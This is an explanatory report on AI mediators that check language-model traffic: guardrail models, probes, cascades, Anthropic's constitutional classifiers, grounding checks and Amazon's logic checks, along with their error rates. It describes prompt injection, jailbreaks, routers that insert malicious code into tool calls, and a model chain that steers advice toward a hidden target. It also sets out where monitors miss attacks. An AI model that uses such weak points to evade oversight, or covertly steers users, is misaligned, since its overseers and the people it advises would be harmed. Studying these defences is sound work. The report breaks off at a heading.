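# AI Mediators Between People and Language Models: How They Check and Shape Outputs, and How Reliable They Are

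## What an AI mediator is and where it sits

An AI mediator is a separate AI component that reads what passes between a person, a language model and the tools the model uses, and can allow, block, change or report it. The primary model is the language model whose outputs or actions the mediator checks. The mediator may be a second language model, a much smaller classifier, or a program that combines models with fixed rules. It applies a policy, a written or formal statement of what its operator forbids. Developers already train most primary models to refuse some requests. A mediator is a further check, which a company can add to a model it did not build and revise without retraining that model.

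Terms for these systems are used loosely. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) proposes definitions for four of them. A prompt guard inspects prompts before they reach the model. Guardrails are constraints on what the model may do. An AI gateway handles routing, usage limits and logging. A generative application firewall is a security layer that coordinates the other three. Any of these can contain a mediator, but a gateway that only routes traffic and counts usage does not.

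The idea of an AI mediator predates current chatbots. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, called for "AI Guardians" that would detect when other AI systems strayed from their programmers' guidelines and bring them back. They had self-driving cars, drones and hospital software in mind, and they did not think a guardian had to be cleverer than the system it watched, just as a circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring it protects. Versions for language models were running by late 2023. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, built a monitor for AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model plan and carry out tasks by itself. Before any step that touched the web or the file system, the monitor, a prompted GPT-3.5, read the agent's written thoughts and next action, scored the step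 for safety from 0 to 100, and halted the run if the score was too low. It also logged suspect behaviour for people to examine. The following month, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, released a guardrail model, which is a mediator trained or prompted to label a text as allowed or forbidden under a policy. The tools that websites then used to moderate posts each enforced one fixed policy, and none distinguished a user's messages from an assistant's replies. Llama Guard took the policy as part of its input and judged messages and replies separately. In the paper's example, asking how to buy a tiger in America is safe, while a reply that recommends stealing one from a zoo counts as criminal planning. The business term "guardian agents" came later. The advisory firm Gartner, in *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, uses it for AI that monitors other AI, and expects these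 agents to progress from quality control to observation to shutting down rogue systems. Microsoft adopted the term in October 2026 for a tool that watches AI systems inside a company's network, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026).

### One message, from request to review

Etikala (2026) warns in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* that a bank's customer-service assistant without guardrails might explain check fraud to a customer or give baking advice. A customer might tell such an assistant that she does not recognise a payment, and ask it to block her card and email a confirmation.

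Her message goes first to the input check. The mediator receives it, often with the earlier conversation, before the primary model has responded. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for NeMo Guardrails, a software library for building such checks, describes an input check that can allow, alter or reject the message. If the assistant looks up documents, such as the bank's terms, a further check can filter or rewrite the retrieved passages before they enter the prompt. This is one place to catch prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads in order to redirect it.

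If the primary model then drafts a reply, the output check receives the draft and may allow, edit or block it. This customer wants something done, so the model also generates a tool call, which is a request to run a command, fetch a page or change something outside the conversation. The tool call goes to an action check, and designs differ in what they pass to it. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the check receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) receive the agent's plan, the proposed call and its exact arguments. The arguments matter in the bank's case because the call could block the wrong customer's card.

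A tool's response can also cause problems. Microsoft's Foundry, a cloud service for building AI applications, therefore offers checks at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. agentgateway (2026), a project that makes a proxy for agent traffic, lists eight points, from before the agent runs to when its session closes.

The mediator is backed by a log and, in many designs, by a person. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads security alerts and proposes responses, such as blocking a network address. The system stores every command, the model's stated reason for it and the result. In a live test, the model proposed 41 actions in response to 54 planted alerts, and the system held all 41 for manual approval and ran none. *GuardianAgentBench*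 involves a person later, after its checks have let the agent retry a faulty call. If the retries run out, the checks block the call for good and alert a human, who receives the complete history and the feedback given to the agent.

### Four roles

A mediator can let traffic through and record its findings for someone to read. Foundry has an "annotate" setting that does this for models, along with a stricter one, "annotate and block". For agents, it offers only "annotate and block".

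A mediator can block messages. In the security system of Koutidis and colleagues, a rejected input never reaches the primary model, and the caller receives a canned refusal.

A mediator can change the text that passes through it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that carries PayPal's traffic to outside and in-house models. For applications that handle sensitive data, a detection model and a set of pattern rules look for personal and payment details in each prompt. The gateway can then block the prompt, mask the details, or replace them with realistic substitutes in the same format and restore the originals in the reply. Masking is simpler but can spoil the task. For example, a model cannot apply an age rule to a masked date of birth.

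And it can advise the primary model, in which case its message goes to the model and the user may never learn of it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) has a chatbot that prepares people for a negotiation and, behind it, a critic model that reads every draft reply. The critic approves the draft or rejects it with a reason, and in one version it can also pass it with a warning and a suggestion. (The "mediator" of that title is the chatbot. The component that does the checking is the critic.)

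Real systems mix these. The guard in *ElephantBroker* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, can pass an action, pass it with a logged warning, block it, hold it for human sign-off, or require the agent to supply evidence first.

A mediator's role also determines what should happen when it fails. At PayPal, the gateway rejects a request if the service that enforces access rules is unavailable, and a prompt does not leave the company if a data-protection check cannot finish. Engineers call this failing closed. The service that collects usage metrics fails open, so traffic continues when it goes down.

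### Before delivery or afterwards

A mediator that only reports can work at any time, including after the fact. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works after each session. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, a model reviews the agent's tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of the session's end and sends suspicious cases to people. Checking actions before they run was still a future aim when OpenAI described the system in March 2026.

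A review half an hour after an agent acts is quick for an audit, but too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that for actions nobody can reverse, such as payments, emails to third parties or changes to live systems, the law will not accept later review on its own if it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Checking beforehand takes time, however, and an agent on a long task may make hundreds of tool calls. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) runs only one check, just before the final reply reaches the user, and gives the mediator the whole record of tool calls and results. This can keep a harmful reply from the user, but it can't stop the tool calls, which have already run.

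### The proxy arrangement

One of two common ways to put a mediator in place is to have the application's own code call it. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes how developers can attach their own function to the prompt, the tool calls or the output. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service that the application calls at an address, which checks a message without generating anything. With this approach, the developer has to remember to call the mediator everywhere it is needed.

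The other way is a proxy, a server that sits between the application and the model and accepts requests in the format the model's provider uses. The operator changes only the address to which the application sends its requests, and the application's code stays the same. All model traffic then passes through the proxy, which checks each request, forwards it, checks the reply and returns it. Because the format is standard, the operator can also change the model behind the proxy, and *Innovative Guardrails for Generative AI* makes this property central to its gateway design.

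The delay a proxy adds depends on what it does. Koutidis and colleagues used language models for both checks, so a request that passed needed three model calls in sequence (input check, primary model, output check). The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine. They consider that tolerable where a person approves each action anyway, but too slow for something like a login. PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers, added a median of 4 milliseconds in a benchmark of its core path. That path consists mostly of rules and counters, with no language model judging the text, so the two figures are better read as the ends of a range than as a direct comparison.

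A proxy also has to see everything it checks. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that the application's encrypted connection usually ends at the gateway, which exposes prompts, tool calls, credentials and replies to whoever operates it. The paper cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers (proxies that forward requests to several model providers) that found malicious code inserted into returned tool calls. *guardscope* (2026) notes that some cloud companies enforce equivalent rules inside their own service instead of on a proxy that the customer runs. The customer then has one fewer machine to trust, but has to trust the provider's checks.

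### Who runs it

The developer of a model, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it can each run a mediator, but for different purposes. A developer or model provider wants to limit harm across all its customers. Microsoft, for example, puts default filters on the models it sells through Foundry and lets only approved customers switch them off. A deploying company has narrower concerns. PayPal's gateway protects payment data, enforces spending caps and controls which employees may use which models. Some of a company's rules also serve its users, such as a bank's rule that keeps card numbers from an outside provider, while others, such as the bank's rule against baking advice, serve only the company.

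Users are in the weakest position. They can run checks on their own machines, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) reports that attackers can evade the client-side defences tried so far against a dishonest router, and that checks that inspect only the replies cannot protect secrets in the outgoing request. But one guardian that Etzioni and Etzioni proposed, the "ethics bot", would learn an individual's moral preferences and follow those instead of the owner's or the government's. Layers between a user and a model can also serve an aim the user did not choose and cannot see. Li (2026) showed this in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* with a chain of models that tilted advice towards a hidden target.

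### Four measures of error

Any mediator can make two kinds of error, and four measures describe how often it makes them. Koutidis and colleagues tested their proxy's input check on 200 log entries containing forbidden instructions, drawn from published test sets, and on 1,000 harmless entries.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 189 | 11 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |

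The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the mediator flags, here 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of forbidden items that it lets through, here 11 in 200, or 5.5%. Recall is the share of forbidden items that it catches, here 94.5%, which is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden, here 189 of 190, or 99.5%. Judging a mediator requires both the false positive rate and recall. The same language model without the proxy flagged no harmless items, a false positive rate of 0%, but caught only 50 of the 200 forbidden items, a recall of 25%.

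Adjusting a mediator often improves one measure and worsens another. The AutoGPT monitor had a recall of 98.3% and a precision of 82.1%, so more than one flag in six was a false alarm. When Naihin and colleagues removed the worked examples from its prompt, precision rose to 90.9% and recall fell to 93.4%. Precision also depends on how common unsafe or off-task outputs are. They made up 30% of the test data by design, but when the researchers checked 100 ordinary AutoGPT outputs by hand, they found one that was off-task and none that was unsafe.

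## How a mediator reaches a verdict on a text

A mediator's error rates depend largely on how it evaluates a text. Four methods are common: fixed rules, guardrail models trained for the task, general-purpose models given a written policy, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the primary model's internal activations instead of its text. Many systems use more than one method.

### Four kinds of judge

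A fixed rule treats the text as a string of characters and compares it with a pattern or a list. A rule for card numbers might look for sixteen digits and then check that the last digit agrees with the other fifteen, as it must on a genuine card. The result is either a match or no match, and finding it takes very little computation. Rules suit anything with a fixed form, which is why PayPal's gateway uses them for payment details. They handle meaning poorly, so a rule against the phrase "mustard gas" blocks a student's question about the use of mustard gas in the First World War.

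Developers make a trained guardrail model by adjusting a language model on labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical weapons. The input classifier reads the user's message inside a template that ends partway through a sentence about whether the conversation was harmful. Its score is the probability it gives to "harmful" as the next word. The output classifier produces a new score at every token (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), so the system can stop a reply partway through. In a test on 10,000 replies to attack prompts, the system stopped the reply too late in 1.17% of cases.

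Such a classifier uses most of its computation to read text. In a sample of Anthropic's traffic, the average request was 19,323 tokens long and the average reply was 607, and the classifiers have to process all of this again. Anthropic kept the computing overhead to 23.7% by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they guarded.

A general-purpose model can act as a mediator without further training. The operator writes the policy into a prompt, adds the text and asks for a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had Google's Gemini models answer yes or no to whether a message asked for help with a cyberattack. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, asked three models for a harm score from 0 to 100. This method is convenient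 because an edit to the policy takes effect with the next message. Rewording the prompt may not help much, though. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement. This is also the most expensive method. A mediator as capable as the primary model can double the cost of a request, and one that reasons in writing before it answers costs even more.

The input to a probe is activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to choosing the next one. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

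score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The primary model has already done most of the computation by producing the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion per token.

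Running a probe while a model serves real users slows the model more than the probe's own computation would suggest. Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI, and held back each piece of text until the probe had scored it. With 64 people using the model at once, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's four graphics processors, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the operator has to pay for that extra processor.

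Probes are also tied to a specific version of a model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that they are fitted to that version's internal representations, whereas a mediator that reads text moves easily between models. Small numerical differences matter less than a change of model. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes and ran them at batch sizes and numerical precisions other than those used in training. The probes stayed stable overall, though two to nine times as many individual verdicts flipped as the change in accuracy suggested.

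### From a score to a verdict

When a judge produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which the mediator flags the text. Alfano and colleagues report their probe's results at two thresholds, on 6,282 recorded sessions in which an AI agent worked for a user. The last two rows of the table below apply the rates from those results to a hypothetical service with a million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful.

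| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmful sessions caught, of 1,000 | 802 | 941 |
| Harmless sessions flagged, of 999,000 | about 9,800 | about 54,300 |

The lower threshold catches 139 more harmful sessions and flags roughly 44,500 more harmless ones. Whether this is better depends on what a flag leads to and how bad a miss would be. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because real attacks are very rare. They gave false alarms on harmless questions about security less weight than misses. With the tenfold weighting, the higher threshold in the table above is better, because the lower one removes 13.9 percentage points of misses but adds about 4.5 points of false positives, which count as 45.

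A false positive rate also depends on the kind of traffic being checked. Alfano and colleagues found that, at the same two thresholds, the probe flagged 0.09% and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, around a tenth of the rates on their main test, which included harder cases.

Sharma and colleagues first set ceilings on the false positive rate for public collections of chats, then searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most attacks within those ceilings. An earlier prototype that prioritized robustness had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

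General models that score in whole numbers are harder to tune because many texts get the same score, so lowering the threshold by one point can flag many more texts at once. In Alfano and colleagues' calibration, a 1% limit allowed 38 false alarms among 3,846 harmless sessions. The probe's threshold could be set to give exactly 38, but the closest Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could get without exceeding the limit was 23.

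A probe scores every token, so a mediator that uses one must combine thousands of scores into a single score. Averaging them dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple averaging probe missed 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but any one token can then cause a false alarm. One probe that did this flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts.

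### Training a classifier from a written constitution

Anthropic generated the training data for its classifiers from a written policy that it calls a constitution, because few companies have thousands of real conversations about making chemical weapons. The policy lists forbidden content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals, and allowed content, such as high-school chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives the example that the policy allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

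Sharma and colleagues used this list to train a classifier. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removed any refusals. The developers then produced more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. They added ordinary harmless requests and trained the classifier on all of it. They found it best to start from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training already shapes what a model treats as harmful, so an assistant might flag any talk of explosives when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

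Adding examples generated from the allowed half of the list improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already contained ordinary harmless requests. A likely reason is that developers compare classifiers at a fixed false positive rate. If a classifier has never learned that questions about household chemicals are harmless, it gives them high scores, and developers have to raise the threshold to let them through, which also lets through some real attacks. The allowed half also includes other crimes, such as making a fake ID, so that this classifier doesn't flag them.

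The finished classifiers still wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, compared with 1.50% of those in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The rate fell with larger classifiers, which suggests that the small model was not capable enough at chemistry to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones.

Developers can also use a judge that needs a lot of compute to train one that needs little. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce the scores of a larger classifier. For the Beam probe, Alfano and colleagues had a language model label more than a million passages. The model worked through a fixed series of policy questions, and each label took several calls. This would be far too slow for live traffic, but the labelling has to happen only once. However, the probe can also learn the labelling model's mistakes.

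### Judging a reply with its conversation

A classifier that receives only the reply may be unable to tell what the reply is about. For example, "Yes, but use twice as much of the second one" could be about baking a cake or making a nerve agent. Anthropic's original output classifier had this limitation. Its input classifier couldn't take the reply into account because it ran before there was one.

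Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the user's prompt and then keeps scoring the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens. The existing input classifier did this well without new training. Running it took about 50% more compute than running the pair, mainly because a larger model now processed the replies.

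Context can also mislead a mediator into blocking harmless text, such as a model's refusal of a harmful request, which makes things worse. To deal with this, Alfano and colleagues labelled each request, action and explanation in a session separately. A comparison probe trained on one label per session was slightly better at identifying harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful passage. Even with the finer labels, at the lower threshold, their probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless passages in sessions that contained harm somewhere, against 0.80% in sessions that contained none. Some of that gap may come from mislabelling, since many of the flagged passages appeared harmful when the researchers read them.

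A mediator needs more context for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, then added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Reading everything in context with a good model is expensive, and most traffic is harmless. A cascade therefore runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier check on whatever the cheap one flags. Let c1 and c2 be the cost per message of the cheap and the costly check, and let p be the share of messages that the cheap check escalates. Every message costs c1, and a share p of them costs c2 as well, so

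expected cost per message = c1 + p·c2

This is less than the cost of running the second check on everything as long as c1 is below (1 − p)·c2.

The mediator catches a forbidden message only if both checks flag it. If the first flags a share r1 of forbidden messages, and the second flags a share r2 of the forbidden messages that reach it, then

total recall = r1·r2

False positive rates multiply in the same way, so a high rate is acceptable in the first check. Its false alarms use some computing, but the user never notices them.

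Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are forbidden. The first check uses 1 unit of compute per message and escalates 10% of all messages to a second check, including 98 of the forbidden ones. The second check uses 20 units per message and flags 95% of the forbidden messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

- The cost is 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 3 units per message, instead of 20.
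- Recall is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%, so the cascade catches about 93 forbidden messages and misses 7.
- Of the 10,000 escalated messages, 9,902 are harmless, and the second check flags about 99 of them. The false positive rate is about 0.1%, where the first check alone would have had nearly 10%.

The second check receives only what the first one forwards, so total recall cannot exceed the first check's recall, r1. If the first check is weak, the cascade either misses many cases or saves little. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports an example from another field, the detection of pop-ups that cover web pages. To keep 95.0% of the pop-ups, the lightweight first detector had to forward 88.6% of the pages, which saved almost nothing. When it forwarded 46.7% of the pages, it kept only 69.0% of the pop-ups.

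r2 is also easy to get wrong because it is the second check's recall only on messages that the first has already flagged. A developer who multiplies two recalls measured separately assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. If they tend to miss the same messages, the true recall is higher than the product, because the first check has already lost most of the messages that the second would miss. But such checks probably raise the same false alarms too, in which case the second check removes few of the first's false alarms, which is its main purpose. If the two checks made identical mistakes, the second would only add delay. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer security, warns that two stages from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs.

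Some cascades use two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues let a message through if the probe's score is low, flag it if the score is high, and consult a Gemini model only in between. Recall is then no longer simply the product of the two stages' recall rates, because the probe catches the clearest cases by itself. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second judge, this arrangement made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. A wider middle band sends more messages to the second check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.15, where a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 escalates scores from 0 to 0.30, and the second check then takes up most of the running time.

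### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published measurements for each step from its first classifiers to a probe-based cascade. The first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds roughly 1% extra computation and has a refusal rate of 0.05%.

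Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation used by four systems on a scale where the earlier design is set to 100. They count a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
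| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The two-stage cascade screens all traffic with a model that costs about a third as much as the second-stage model, and escalates about 10% of it. With c2 set to 1, the formula gives a total cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage should then account for 77% of the total, which is the share the researchers report. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model rather than from cascading.

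In the final system, a probe runs the first stage, so c1 is close to zero. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces compute from 0.43 to about 0.055. This roughly eightfold reduction is again in line with the reported figure. The second stage flags exchanges using a weighted average of the probe's raw score (0.55) and the classifier's score (0.45). Combining the scores works because the probe's errors and the classifier's are more independent than those of two text classifiers.

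The fall in refusals was probably smaller than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. The first figure is an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The second comes from a month of running the new system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the common scale in the table, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The two overhead figures also refer to different primary models, so the fall from 100 to 3.5 is a better guide to the saving. Red-teamers, whom Anthropic paid to attack the system, found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. The four vulnerability rates in the table are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 findings, so the smaller differences between them mean little.

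### What developers run in late 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both using cascades that start with a probe by early 2026, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a different design in OpenAI's 2025 systems, where a fast classifier picked out sensitive topics such as biology and sent only those conversations to a more compute-intensive check. Probes have since spread further. Alfano and colleagues cite work on them from October 2026 by the research company Goodfire, which built monitors for cyber misuse on Kimi K3, and from November 2026 by OpenAI.

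Their own probe for Beam, also from November, may make the second stage unnecessary. At the lower threshold it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent sessions, while Kimi K3, prompted with the written policy, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test's correct answers. For whole sessions the gap was small, at 94.1% against 92.6%. On single requests outside any session, all three general models did better than the probe when false positives had to stay low. The probe also enforces one fixed policy, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

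Software for running probes is becoming easier to get. Reflection AI has published instructions for using its probe with two common programs for serving models, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that can either stop a reply before the next token or observe it without slowing it down. Running a probe requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. Unless the provider runs a probe for it, the company can use only rules, guardrail models and prompted judges.

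## Checking answers against documents, searches and formal rules

A mediator can also check whether an answer is correct. A policy on harmful content doesn't help with this, so the mediator needs something to compare the answer with, such as a document, web search results or a set of rules written in formal logic.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A grounding check compares an answer with a document that the operator trusts. Suppose the bank customer who doesn't recognise a payment asks what happens next. Under the bank's terms, customers must report such a payment within 13 months, and the bank promises a refund by the end of the next business day. The assistant replies that she has 13 months to report the payment, the refund will take ten days, and her replacement card will be free.

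The mediator first splits the reply into claims that make sense on their own. It must rewrite "It will take ten days to refund" as "the bank will take ten days to refund the unrecognised payment", because the next steps handle each claim separately. The mediator then searches the terms for the passage closest to each claim. Finally, a language model or a smaller trained classifier labels the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

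| Claim | Closest passage in the terms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has 13 months to report the payment | Report within 13 months | Supported |
| The refund will take ten days | Refund by the end of the next business day | Contradicted |
| The replacement card is free | None | Unsupported |

The mediator still has to combine these into one result. The strictest rule passes an answer only if the document supports every claim, and this reply fails. Under that rule, longer answers are more likely to be wrongly rejected. If the check wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a correct answer with ten claims passes with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the mediator would flag roughly one in four such answers. An operator could flag only contradictions instead, but then invented claims would pass if the document didn't address them.

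Keeping "contradicted" and "unsupported" separate is useful because they call for different fixes. The passage shows how to correct the refund claim. The claim about the card may have to be removed, or the search may have missed the right passage.

A document can also support a false claim or omit a true one. If the bank shortened the reporting deadline last month and nobody updated the document, the first claim is supported but false. The replacement card may well be free even though the terms never mention it.

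### Letting the mediator search the web

Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, wrote guardrail policies for chatbots that advise refugees and asylum seekers. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that mediators given only the text often approved answers they could not verify. For example, a mediator cannot tell from a reply alone whether the aid organisation it recommends exists or whether the law it cites is still in force.

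The team therefore built a mediator that could search the web, and took it to a conference in June 2026. Thirty-five participants chose scenarios and policies, then compared the verdicts of a judge with tools and a judge without them on the same replies. The verdicts matched 90% of the time, and the tools changed the supporting evidence more often than the verdict. One search confirmed the factual claims in an answer about asylum, which raised the score. Another found an error that the judge without tools had missed, which lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline.

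The 90% figure is hard to interpret because the judges differed so much in how often they searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, and GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2. A judge that hardly ever searches works almost the same way in both conditions, so its verdicts would mostly agree whether or not searching helps. The session also had no answer key, so there is no way to tell which verdict was right when the two differed. The session does suggest that giving a mediator a search tool does not ensure that it will search, and that an operator who wants facts looked up may have to require it.

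A mediator that checks an answer by searching the web still measures only whether sources support the answer. Using search results instead of a single document helps when that document is out of date, but also introduces errors from the web.

### Turning rules into formulas

Grounding checks that match each claim to a passage have trouble when an answer depends on several rules at once. Amazon sells a check designed for such cases, called Automated Reasoning checks, through its cloud division AWS. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which Amazon's researchers first posted in November 2025, explain it with the admission rules of a park:

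- Entry costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Anyone who uses credits has their discount capped at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough.

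Before the service goes live, a language model translates the policy into formulas over named variables. The low-season rule becomes

isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

The company's experts can then inspect the formulas, test them on sample questions and fix them. Language models translate each answer into premises P (she is a senior, it is low season, she has $35.40) and a conclusion C (she can't enter). Call the policy's formulas M. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, then looks for a case where M and P hold but C is false. If there is no such case, C follows from the rules and the answer is "valid". If C is false in every case that fits M and P, the answer is "invalid". If C is true in some of those cases and false in others, the answer is "satisfiable", meaning it is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them.

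The chatbot's answer is satisfiable. Without credits, the senior pays $22.50 after the discount, plus the $10 fee and tax, for a total of $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. If she buys 15 credits for $9, her discount shrinks and the charge before tax rises to $38.125, but she pays only $23.125 of it in cash. Her total, including the credits and tax, is about $35.34, so she can get in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, accepted the chatbot's answer when the researchers asked them to check it.

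If the formulas accurately capture the policy and the answer, the solver's verdict is correct, and the solver can list the rules behind it or give a counterexample. The remaining errors come from translation into formulas. To reduce them, the service has several models translate each answer and uses the solver to check whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree, or the service reports the translation as ambiguous.

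### What "99% accuracy" means

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues report fuller results on 1,689 test items, 1,131 of them valid under the policy and 558 invalid. They count an approval as a positive, so their "false positive" is a wrong answer that was approved, which this report calls a miss. The table compares Amazon's check with language models prompted to act as judges, including two grounding prompts from earlier research.

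| Check | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding prompt, whole response | 49.1% | 87.6% | 21.7% |
| Grounding prompt, span by span | 15.2% | 70.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| Logic check, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Logic check, three translations agreeing | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5.6% |

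The advertised 99% appears to be what the researchers call soundness, the share of all items that the check does not wrongly approve. In its strictest setting, the check approved 10 wrong answers out of 1,689 items, a soundness of 99.4%. A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. Accuracy, the share of items classified correctly, was 42.4%, because the check did not approve 962 of the 1,131 correct answers.

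Someone who receives an answer marked "valid" will mostly care about the last column. The logic check does best there, but it leads by 1.7 percentage points over a single reasoning model that approved more than three times as many correct answers. With only one translation, the logic check did slightly worse than the reasoning model on this measure, so the gain in reliability seems to come largely from requiring the translations to agree. The strict setting makes sense where a wrong approval would have serious consequences and a person can handle everything the check doesn't approve. It would not suit a chatbot that has to answer most questions by itself.

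The first step also matters for grounding. Judging a response part by part cut the share of wrong answers approved from about half to less than a sixth. Both grounding prompts may do worse here than they would on ordinary documents, because this test requires strict logical validity. An answer like the chatbot's, which is right only if the visitor ignores the credits, counts as wrong, but a judge looking for support in a passage could easily approve it.

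### Errors in translation

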